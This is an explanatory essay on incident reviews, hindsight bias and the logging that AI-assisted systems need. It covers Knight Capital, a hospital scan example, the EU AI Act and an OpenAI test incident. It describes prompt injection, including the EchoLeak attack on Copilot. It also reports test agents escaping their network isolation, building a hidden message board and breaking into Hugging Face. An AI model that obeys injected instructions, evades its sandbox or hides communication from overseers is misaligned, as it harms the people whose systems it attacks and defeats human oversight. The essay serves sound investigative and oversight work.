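# Finding ignored warnings after an incident: root-cause reviews, hindsight bias and the logs of AI-assisted systems

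## What a retrospective review is and why it finds earlier warnings

A retrospective review examines, after an event, what happened, what people knew beforehand and what they decided. Hospitals hold such reviews after an unexpected death, safety boards after a crash, software companies after an outage, and AI developers after one of their systems does damage. The reviewers work from evidence such as logs, emails, X-ray images and people's memories. Usually they find that a person or an automated system had raised an alarm earlier and that nobody acted on it. Interpreting that alarm is harder than finding it, because the reviewers know an outcome that the people they are judging could not yet see.

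### The emails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a software error there ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The main public record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

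Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, SMARS, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. A technician missed one server, which still had Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much had been filled and did not retest the rest of the function. When flagged orders reached the missed server, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were full, turning 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades.

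Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff. The emails referred to SMARS and named an error, "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. In one attempt at a repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

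Knight "ignored error messages", in the summary that headed MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013). What the SEC found is narrower. Knight had not designed these messages as system alerts, and its staff generally did not review them when they arrived. "Ignored" suggests that somebody looked and looked away. It helps to split the life of a signal into steps:

1. A person or a system records it. Knight's system did, in real time.
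2. Somebody receives it. The emails went to a group of staff.
3. Somebody reads it. This is where things stopped at Knight, as far as the order goes.
4. The reader understands it. Nobody can know whether Knight's staff would have. The messages named a function nine years out of use, and "disabled" is an odd word for something that was about to run.
5. Somebody acts on it. Nobody did.

The next step in a review depends largely on where the signal was lost. If nobody read it, reviewers can examine the design of the alerts and the duties of the staff. If somebody read it and dismissed it, they can examine that person's judgement.

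With AI systems, gaps in the records can hide earlier warnings. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services that found 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors. A reviewer who searches only the automated alerts will miss those reports. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

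### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root-cause analysis | A structured review that works back from an incident to the conditions that produced it | A hospital traces a wrong dose to two drugs with near-identical labels |
| Look-back search | A search of stored records for earlier events of the same kind that nobody reported | An engineer searches last year's logs for other updates that missed a server |
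| Candidate warning | An earlier signal that a review turns up, before anyone has settled whether it deserved action at the time | Knight's 97 emails |
| Automated recommendation | A flag, score, alert or proposed action that a system gives to a person who decides | Software marks a spot on a chest X-ray |
| Override | A person's decision not to follow an automated recommendation | The radiologist judges the spot harmless |
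| Hindsight bias | The tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was | A colleague who knows of the later cancer finds the spot obvious |
| Outcome bias | The tendency to judge the same decision as worse when it turned out badly | Colleagues fault the radiologist only if the patient falls ill |
| Base rate | How common the harm is among all the cases a system looks at | 10 dangerous accounts among 100,000 |
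| Sensitivity | The share of harmful cases that the system flags | It flags 9 of the 10, or 90% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless cases that the system flags | It flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990, or 1% |
| Predictive value | The share of flagged cases that are harmful | 9 of some 1,009 flags, or 0.9% |
| Back-test | Running a detector or rule on past cases to see what it would have flagged | An analyst runs this year's detector on last year's accounts |

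The account figures are invented and belong to one imaginary system. It catches nine dangerous accounts in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless account in a hundred, which sounds good, yet its operators would meet about 111 harmless accounts for every dangerous one. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the predictive value is

(s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Because b is tiny here, harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. If one account in a hundred were dangerous, the same detector's predictive value would rise from 0.9% to about 48%. Knowing the detector's sensitivity is therefore not enough to judge how informative a flag was.

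### How investigators work backwards

Most reviews in the software industry, where they are called post-mortems, are informal. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill*, an article on what companies do with their post-mortems, describes the usual form. A few days after the incident, a group meets for an hour, goes through a timeline and writes a list of fixes. The article also reports an industry survey in which 91% of respondents considered collecting such fixes the core purpose of a post-mortem. The more formal methods differ mainly in how far from the incident reviewers have to look.

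Five whys, a method from Toyota's factories, traces a single chain of causes by repeatedly asking why. Knight lost the money because its router sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. The router sent them because one server ran Power Peg, which was there because a technician had missed that server. Nobody noticed because no second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The method is quick and needs no training, but its result depends heavily on which question the investigator asks at each step. Asking why Power Peg never stopped sending orders leads to the missing retest of 2005, while asking why nothing cut the router off leads to Knight's risk limits.

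RCA2 ("RCA squared", for root cause analyses and actions) is a procedure for hospitals that the US National Patient Safety Foundation published in 2015. A hospital chooses what to review by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, so a near miss can qualify. A small team interviews those involved, sets out the sequence of events and writes statements that link each cause to its effect and to the event. The team ranks its corrections by strength, with redesigned equipment above training and reminders. The team looks for weaknesses in the system of care and leaves disciplining individuals to other channels. Whether such analyses stop accidents from recurring is disputed.

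An investigator using CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) starts from the controls that should have kept the system safe and works out why they didn't. In an outline for engineers by the software company Red Hat, the investigator gathers the basic facts, draws the control structure, examines each component's part in the loss, looks for flaws that cut across components, and proposes improvements. At Knight, this would quickly lead to the account where the unwanted shares piled up. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The main risk screen relied on people watching it and did not display the limits they were supposed to watch for.

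AcciMap, from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, is a diagram with levels running from government and regulators at the top, through company and management, to staff and equipment at the bottom. The investigator places every contributing decision or condition on its level and draws arrows to show influence. For Knight, the market access rule would go at the top, the compliance reviews that never covered a malfunction in SMARS in the middle, and the missed server at the bottom. The diagram is good at showing that people far from the incident shaped it, but it gives little help in deciding which influence mattered most.

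Methods for reviewing AI failures are newer. Sidhu and colleagues describe one for AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves. It traces a failure through the system's training, its circumstances (such as the tools it could use) and its errors (such as misreading a request), and specifies which logs an investigator needs for each.

Many investigators now reject the idea that an accident has one root cause. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, a handbook on human error, holds that accidents come from multiple factors, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. Knight is a good example. The SEC's order listed several measures that could each have averted the losses or exposed the fault: a second check of the installation, a procedure that brought the emails into Knight's monitoring, and a retest in 2005. An investigator who calls the absence of any one of these the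 root cause is making a choice. Hollnagel and Macleod, in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, go further and describe the search for a cause as a psychological and social process that can never be completely free of bias. Leveson (2004), the MIT engineer behind CAST, argued that the accident model an investigator starts with influences both the data he collects and the causes he identifies.

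*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching slides, describes "root cause seduction", in which belief in a single cause gives investigators an illusion of control, so they fix the symptom and the same accident happens again. Knight had done something similar after October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not examine more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system. The SEC criticised this narrow response.

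It is hard to say how much of the quarrel over "root cause" is about words. *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice*, by Goode, Salmon and colleagues, describes systems thinking as now the dominant approach in the safety science literature. Practice is more mixed. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* reports on twelve engineers observed at one company, where developers spoke of a "root cause" twice as often as security engineers and operations engineers hardly used the term. Red Hat says that most organisations that do root-cause analysis look for all the contributing causes anyway, and if that is true, the name does little harm.

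### Why a search that starts from the outcome finds precursors

All these methods start from the harm and work backward. The classic study of how this affects evidence is *Pearl Harbor* (1962), in which the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack in December 1941 was a surprise when American intelligence had so much material. The relevant pieces were spread across several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of them, and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them. Others were lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, which she called noise. Earlier signs of an attack had also come to nothing, and according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, these false alarms had lowered America's guard.

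Which reports count as noise depends on what happened next. If Japan had attacked Siberia, historians would now be collecting the reports about Siberia and treating those about Hawaii as clutter. A reader who knows the target can find the few relevant reports in an afternoon, which the analysts of 1941 could not do. The book's foreword instead emphasises "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on familiar dangers at the expense of likely ones. This diagnosis is harsher because an organisation can try to widen the range of dangers it considers, whereas a flood of reports is partly bad luck.

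In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the British sociologist Barry Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three disasters and found common features, including rigid beliefs within institutions, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one, and neglect of complaints from outsiders. Two years later he called the long build-up to a disaster "incubation". *Disaster Incubation*, an introduction to the idea, explains that the contributing factors need not be secret, since people may half know about them and neglect them, or think nothing can be done. Turner's definition of a disaster, which the Portuguese slides *A incubação dos desastres* reproduce from a later edition of his book, includes the collapse of precautions that people had until then accepted as adequate. If those precautions had seemed adequate, there will nearly always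 be old records that seemed normal at the time but look alarming after the disaster.

Knight's incubation could start in October 2011 with the test data, in 2005 with the counter, or in 2003 when the firm left Power Peg on its servers. The concept includes no rule for how far back an investigator should look. The further back he looks, the more he finds, for reasons that have little to do with the accident. Suppose a reviewer can look in 20 places, and each has a one-in-ten chance of containing something that resembles a warning, whether or not harm followed. If the places are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The chance would be the same at a firm where nothing ever went wrong, but nobody holds an inquiry into that firm. Turner's inquiries and Wohlstetter's archive cover only cases that ended badly.

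Even a signal with a real connection to the harm looks more informative to someone who starts from the harm than to someone who starts from the signal. In the invented example, a reviewer who starts from a dangerous account finds a flag nine times in ten, but an operator who started from a flag found a dangerous account less than once in a hundred. Hindsight bias adds to this effect. Henriksen and Kaplan warn in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning* that reviews of medical error which start from the outcome can miss why people's actions made sense at the time.

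Precursors are still useful. The imaginary flag raised the chance of danger from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, which might well justify a second look but would hardly justify calling the police. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later paper on Pearl Harbor, similarly treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting the decision maker now and waiting to learn more. The choice depends on the signals, how likely each scenario was to begin with, and how fast the crisis is moving.

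A reviewer who has found a precursor still has to ask whether somebody received it and could have understood it as a warning, whether it deserved action at the time given everything else coming in, and whether the records are enough to answer either question. For Knight, the SEC's order is good evidence on the first question because it gives the number, timing and wording of the emails. It does not give the figure that would matter most for the second, which is how many such emails Knight's staff received on a morning when nothing was wrong.

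## What an AI-assisted system must record before anything goes wrong

An investigator who wants to know how many emails Knight's staff received on an ordinary morning needs records of ordinary mornings, which nobody can create after the accident. Reviewers of an automated recommendation also need records made at the time, for example of which software version produced it, how it looked on the screen and why somebody rejected it. People can try to remember their reasons later, but by then they know the outcome. Whoever sets up the system therefore has to anticipate the reviewer's questions and give each one a field in the log.

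### A flag on a brain scan

In an invented example, a hospital uses software to flag head CT scans that may show bleeding. At 02:14 one night, the software flags the scan of a man who has fallen. The radiologist on duty disagrees and reports no bleed. Two days later the man returns with a bleed in his brain, and the hospital opens a review.

The hospital might have kept either a full log or a thin one, which is a single line with the time, the scan number, the software's name and the word "positive".

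| The reviewer's question | Entry in the full log | Answer from the thin log |
|---|---|---|
| What did the software analyse? | The scan number, the set of images used and a digital fingerprint of the files | The scan, but not which images |
| Which software made the flag? | Bleed detector, version 4.2, in use since 11 March | The product, but not the version |
| What score triggers a flag? | 0.50 or more | None |
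| What was the output? | A score of 0.57 and an outline on the left side of the brain | "Positive" |
| What did the screen show? | An orange icon in the list of scans, no score, and the outline only after a click | None |
| Who opened it, and when? | Radiologist 17 opened the scan at 02:31 and the outline at 02:33 | None |
| What did she decide? | She rejected the flag at 02:36 and signed the report at 02:38 | None |
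| Why? | "Calcification, same as on the 2024 scan" | None |
| What happened next? | A second scan two days later showed a bleed on the right | None |

A reviewer with only the thin log can tell that the system recorded a signal, but not who received, read or understood it. He would see "no bleed" in the patient's file and probably conclude that the software was right and the radiologist ignored it. With the full log, he would lean toward the opposite conclusion, because he could see that the radiologist opened the outline and gave a reason that a colleague can check against the older scan. The software had marked the left side of the brain and the bleed appeared on the right, so the flag was probably a false alarm that happened to come before a real bleed.

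The score and the threshold matter for a different reason. Suppose the software has read 10,000 scans at this hospital and flagged 600, of which 300 really showed a bleed. Its predictive value is 50%, so rejecting a flag looks like a coin toss. But suppose 200 of the 600 flags had scores between 0.50 and 0.60, and only 20 of those were bleeds. For a flag like the one at 02:14 the predictive value is then 10%, while for the other 400 flags it is 70%. In the thin log all 600 are simply "positive", and the reviewer cannot tell a marginal flag from a strong one. (A score of 0.57 doesn't mean a 57% chance of a bleed unless somebody has checked the scores against outcomes.)

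The log also has to cover the 9,400 scans that the software did not flag. If 20 of them turned out to show a bleed, the software caught 300 of 320 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 94%, and wrongly flagged 300 of the 9,680 scans without a bleed, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. A hospital that logs only the flags can't calculate either figure. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats logging by hand or by sampling as a gap for any high-risk system.

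The record includes the version number because software changes. If the hospital reruns the scan on this year's version and gets 0.90, that result is a back-test, not a record of what the radiologist saw. The number is also of little use unless somebody can trace it to the software itself. In *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, the developer gives each dataset and each training run its own identifier so that an investigator can reconstruct how a particular model was made.

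Designers easily forget to record what the operator saw and decided. The mandatory log fields in *ComplianceAtlas* are the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags, but not the operator's decision. The AI monitoring software described in *Traccia* (2026) comes closer, because it stores the model's identifier and fingerprints of the input and output, and links them to the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. The display matters too, because the same score may appear as an orange icon among forty other orange icons or as a red box that the radiologist has to close before she can continue, which is a much stronger warning. If the hospital logs the version of the display software and its settings, it can recreate the screen later without storing thousands of screenshots.

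### What AI agents add

The bleed detector produces one output for one reader. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anybody looks, using tools such as a browser, a programming environment or a bank account, and something can go wrong at any step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which describes the method for AI agents mentioned earlier, gives the most detailed account of what to record. The table lists its three groups of causes and the records that help an investigator test each.

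| Causes | What they include | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | System prompts, logs from the scaffolding, documentation, and a list of changes for each version |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, faulty or insecure tools, and missing, false or malicious information | The user's prompts, web pages and other outside material, and each tool's version, permissions and errors |
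| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | The model's reasoning traces, responses and actions |

In the paper's scheme, reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers or acts), the model's actions, and basic data such as timestamps help with all three groups. The label "cognitive" refers to faults that an observer can see in the agent's behaviour. Ezell and his co-authors do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does, and they warn that explicit reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

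One incident can have causes in every group. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. The page is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter is a system factor, and obeying the page instead of the user is a cognitive error. The groups are useful because different people can correct different causes. The developer can build the filter, and the company using the agent can block the site.

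An example from the paper shows how a missing record can point an investigator to the wrong group. A customer-service agent normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. Sometimes the order database rejects the request because it has received too many, and the agent gives generic advice instead. An investigator who has only the conversation would suspect the model's judgement, because the record that the agent never got the information is in the database error.

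Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and make Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after outside researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's or had recognised them and complied anyway. These faults probably need different repairs. To tell which fault occurred and whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts that followed, the reasoning traces and the history of Copilot's defences.

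Their advice separates what goes into an incident report from what a company keeps in case an investigator asks:

- The report should give the exact versions of the model and the system, settings that are not sensitive, a description of the tools, and the activity logs with private material removed.
- The company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. It should also keep a record of how the agent got access to each tool, and of the tool's state before, during and after use. For an agent that shops online, this would include the contents of the shopping cart.
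- For serious incidents it should be ready to give investigators secure access to the same version of the model, so that they can run the incident again.

The paper does not test this framework on an incident with complete records, and much of the framework depends on voluntary action by companies. I think it also has a gap that matters for ignored warnings, because it mostly covers the agent, while the person who approved the agent's actions is often central to a review. A security standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, covers the approver. As quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), it calls for audit logs that record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision for security-critical actions.

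*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share a task, no single log captures the whole decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem between organisations, which have no shared way to combine their evidence. A simple precaution is to give every task an identifier that all the agents, tools and approval screens write into their own logs. Without one, an investigator has to match entries by time, which gets difficult when many agents are working at once.

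### What the law requires

The main law on AI logs is the EU's AI Act, and its logging duties cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists products already covered by EU safety law. National Law Review names medical devices among them, so the bleed detector would normally fall under Annex I. None of the logging duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively.

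| Rule | What it requires | Must anyone record the human's response? | In application |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12(1) and (2) | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | Not expressly | From the postponed dates |
| AI Act, Article 12(3) | Systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must log a minimum set of facts | The identity of those who verified a match, but not their verdict | From 2 December 2027 |
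| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep these automatic logs for at least six months | Only if the log already contains it | From the postponed dates |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must do the same | Only if the log already contains it | From the postponed dates |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | No, since this is a duty to report | Formally from 2 August 2026 |
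| ISO/IEC 24970 | A voluntary standard for logging events in AI systems | Buyers should not assume so | A draft in 2025 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with automated lane keeping must carry a data recorder | Yes, when the driver takes over | Since January 2021 |

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the events to log by their purpose. They are events relevant for identifying risks or substantial modifications, for the provider's monitoring after sale, and for the deployer's monitoring in use. It is debatable whether this includes what a person did with the output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, logs of machine events alone do not satisfy the Article, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check or decide. It proposes a log that would include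 the points at which somebody exercised oversight and who owned the final decision.

That would make a better log, but the Article's wording only weakly supports requiring it, because it explicitly calls for a record of the people involved only for remote identification systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) treats Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, as the stronger basis for demanding fuller records. A bare log may meet part of the duty to record without showing that anybody could have overseen the decision in question.

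The minimum record for remote identification covers only the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could learn from it that two officers checked a match, but not whether they accepted it. The investigator also couldn't use it to find people the system missed, because it need not include inputs that produced no match.

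Articles 19 and 26(6) apply to logs that the system generates automatically and that the company in question controls. Both Articles require these logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. In the invented hospital, the radiologist's rejection and her reason would probably be stored in the hospital's own reporting software. A hospital could therefore keep every log that Article 26(6) covers and still lose the rejection and the reason, which a reviewer most needs.

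Two provisions of the 2026 regulation narrow these duties further. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may also limit Articles 12 and 19 for medical devices and certain other products if existing product law protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

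Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents after harm has occurred, but not near misses. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, they are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 otherwise. Until the provider has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence that a hurried repair might destroy. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and deaths and injuries go through the reporting system for devices. The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the Article seems likely to have little practical effect before December 2027.

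ISO/IEC 24970 could eventually supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. It was still a draft in 2025, and anyone planning to rely on it should check its current stage in ISO's catalogue. Its stated scope is the logging of events in AI systems, so a hospital that wants the radiologist's decision in the log should write that into its contract with the supplier. Even a finished standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The EU gave late standards as one reason for the postponement.

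UN Regulation 157 is the clearest of these rules about recording what people do. It covers cars that keep their lane and speed by themselves, and it requires a recorder that notes when the system switches on, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The recorder must also note when the driver switches the system off or overrides it, and whether she used the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator. Each entry has a date and a time to the second, so an investigator can see how long the driver took to respond to a warning. He cannot see whether she was looking at the road or why she braked, which the rule does not require the recorder to capture. A driver responds through controls that the car already monitors, whereas a radiologist's disagreement with an AI system may leave no trace unless the software includes a way to record it.

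### How long to keep it, and at what cost

A reviewer can find a warning only if the log is kept until the harm occurs, and then until somebody stops the routine deletion of records. The harm came two days after the warning for the man with the fall, but with a missed tumour it could take years. About eight months passed between the flag on a ChatGPT account and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. Whether or not the Act applied there, a company that deleted such a record after six months, the Act's minimum, would have lost it about two months before the attack.

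Ordinary retention periods can be even shorter. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. They recommend that developers similarly keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as handling money, even when nobody has reported an incident. The second suggestion matters more for finding ignored warnings, because an extension that depends on somebody noticing a problem will not preserve the signals that nobody noticed. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, and an investigator may then be unable to reconstruct an incident.

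The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for certain AI systems, order a company to retain data needed to assess its compliance. This power covers, for example, many chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model, but an order cannot recover data the company has already deleted.

Keeping detailed logs for a long time puts privacy at risk. The full log of one brain scan holds a patient's medical data and a minute-by-minute account of a radiologist's work, which her employer could use to measure her speed. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed logging with Article 12 in mind. Its developers could then trace exactly what had happened in a customer's case, but the log identified only the customer's organisation, not the individual who checked the output. Adding individuals would have meant changing how users log in and might have conflicted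 with data privacy. Sidhu and colleagues note that the less personal data a log contains, the harder it is to trace an incident. Replacing names with codes helps, though they add that attackers can sometimes recover identities from such data. A hospital could separately store the key that links "Radiologist 17" to a name and open it only for a formal review.

Storage need not cost much if the hospital separates small records from large ones. A head scan of 200 images takes about 100 megabytes, so 10,000 scans take about a terabyte. The nine answers in the full log might take two kilobytes per scan, or 20 megabytes for all 10,000. The hospital already stores the images for medical reasons, so the log needs only a reference to them and a fingerprint to show that the files have not changed. The hospital can keep these small records for years and delete bulky technical data sooner. This is harder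 with agents, because the web pages and tool outputs they read are often both the bulkiest part of the log and the part an investigator needs.

The radiologist's time is the scarcer resource. If typing a reason takes 15 seconds, giving one for each of 10,000 scans takes about 42 hours. Giving one only for the flags she rejects, about 300 of them, takes 75 minutes and still covers the cases that a review is most likely to examine. But asking only about rejections makes disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing, which is a bad incentive in a system that depends on her judgement. A short question after a random sample of agreements would reduce the imbalance and give reviewers something to compare the rejections with.

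Ezell and colleagues observe that uncertainty about legal liability also discourages companies from keeping thorough records, since a full log can help the other side in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim over an AI agent. This could counter the legal disincentive, because a company that expected to need such a report would have a financial reason to start logging before anything went wrong.

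## Opening the review and building the timeline

A full log is only useful if it survives the first days after an incident, when engineers are wiping and rebuilding the machines that hold it. Reviewers then have to put its entries in order without mixing up what people knew at the time and what they learned later. OpenAI's hacking incident of July 2026 is a good case for studying both because the company published a detailed chronology and its outside investigators published the terms they had worked under.

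That month OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. The models being tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, and a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other. They got around both restrictions and set up a message board inside Artifactory, the software store from which they installed packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found evidence of this only on 20 July. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI described several earlier occasions when its staff had noticed something wrong or its monitoring tools had flagged it.

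### The first steps

Reviewers need to preserve the records before they ask what went wrong. The person opening the review switches off automatic deletion, starting with whatever expires soonest (often chat messages), and asks staff in writing to keep their notes. Engineers copy the affected machines before repairing them, take a digital fingerprint of each copy, and store the copies where the people and software under review cannot change them.

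Repairing a system can conflict with preserving its records. On 5 July, after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, OpenAI took it offline, kept its storage, and brought up a rebuilt version early the next day. The outside investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report OpenAI's assurance that the switch erased every message on the board. That is consistent with OpenAI having kept the storage if the old copy still holds the messages. Some record did survive, because OpenAI later quoted a message from May. But reviewers also need access to the surviving records, and the investigators saw none of the board's activity between 26 June and 6 July and only one agent's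 transcript from before the switch.

The agents soon built another board, and OpenAI copied that one on 20 July. By then agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the entries but could not rule it out. A daily copy, kept where agents could not write to it, would have removed most of the doubt.

An AI model is also evidence, because investigators can rerun it to see whether it behaves the same way again. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, which had done most of the hacking, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not query it either. This was sensible containment, but it prevented the investigators from running that test.

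Outsiders may also demand that a company preserve its records. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to keep internal documents. A company in that position has to keep more records than its reviewers think they need.

The reviewers should next write down which systems, dates and questions they will cover, and why. The start date is usually the hardest choice. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dated the start of the incident to 9 July. The outside inquiry covered events from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI eventually dated the first message-board post to 12 May and found that agents had first written a file to Artifactory on 20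 April. A timeline starting on 9 July would have missed every warning before the intrusion.

As a precaution, reviewers can tie the start date to an event unrelated to any known warning, such as the day the research model's training began. They should be free to move it earlier if the evidence warrants it. The end date should be when the company contained the problem, not when the harm stopped. Hugging Face was free of the agents by the end of 13 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to find out what had happened came on 19 July, so a review that ended on 13 July would leave out the whole response.

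The team can be small. It needs somebody who understands the work, somebody who can read the logs, and enough authority to demand records from other departments. It should not include anyone who made or approved a decision under review, or their managers. If a senior executive may have approved one of those decisions, the team should report to the board. AI incidents tend to involve several departments. OpenAI lists alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training a model) as areas of expertise that a response may need.

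Interviews should start quickly, one person at a time, before the witnesses hear each other's accounts or read a draft. The group meeting that many software companies hold after an incident gets this backwards, because the first confident speaker can influence what everybody else remembers. A better order is to let the witness tell the story without help, then show her the alert as it appeared on her screen, and only then ask about gaps or contradictions. For the OpenAI staff on call on 27 June, useful questions would include:

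- What did you think was happening when you first saw the alert?
- How many other alerts were you handling?
- What would have made you stop the run, and did you think you had the authority?
- Whom did you tell, and in what words?

The interviewer should also note what the witness already knows about the outcome. Anyone at OpenAI interviewed after 26 August could have read the company's published account first.

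### Who investigates

A company can investigate itself or invite outsiders on terms it helps set. In a few industries, it may also face an investigator with legal powers, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) or England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). Neither covers AI companies in general, but both are possible models for an investigator that would.

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Candour |
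|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Potentially everything, at once | Low, because the reviewers work for the organisation they are reviewing | Colleagues may talk freely or fear for their jobs, and a court may obtain the notes |
| Outsiders on the company's terms | Whatever the company agrees to provide | Partial, because they reach their own conclusions but the company can limit the questions | Staff talk voluntarily and usually without legal protection |
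| NTSB | It can compel evidence by subpoena | High, because it is separate from the transport companies and their regulators | Interviews often become public, but litigants cannot use the Board's final report in a damages suit |
| HSSIB | It can enter premises and require documents and answers | High, because it is separate from the hospitals and their regulator | The law forbids it to disclose most of the evidence it gathers |

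Investigators with legal powers still need the company's help. Under the NTSB's "party system", an airline or aircraft maker can send engineers to work on the investigation, but not lawyers or insurers, and the Board alone decides the probable cause. Investigators of AI incidents would probably need a similar arrangement, since few outsiders know how a particular company trains and tests its models.

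HSSIB goes furthest in protecting witnesses. If a nurse tells its investigators that she silenced an alarm because it had already gone off forty times that night, the Health and Care Act 2022 generally bars HSSIB from passing her statement to her employer or to a patient's lawyer. Exceptions include a High Court order and a serious, continuing risk to patients. This protection gives the nurse less reason to hide the false alarms, which a reviewer needs to know about. However, the patient's family cannot check the testimony behind the findings.

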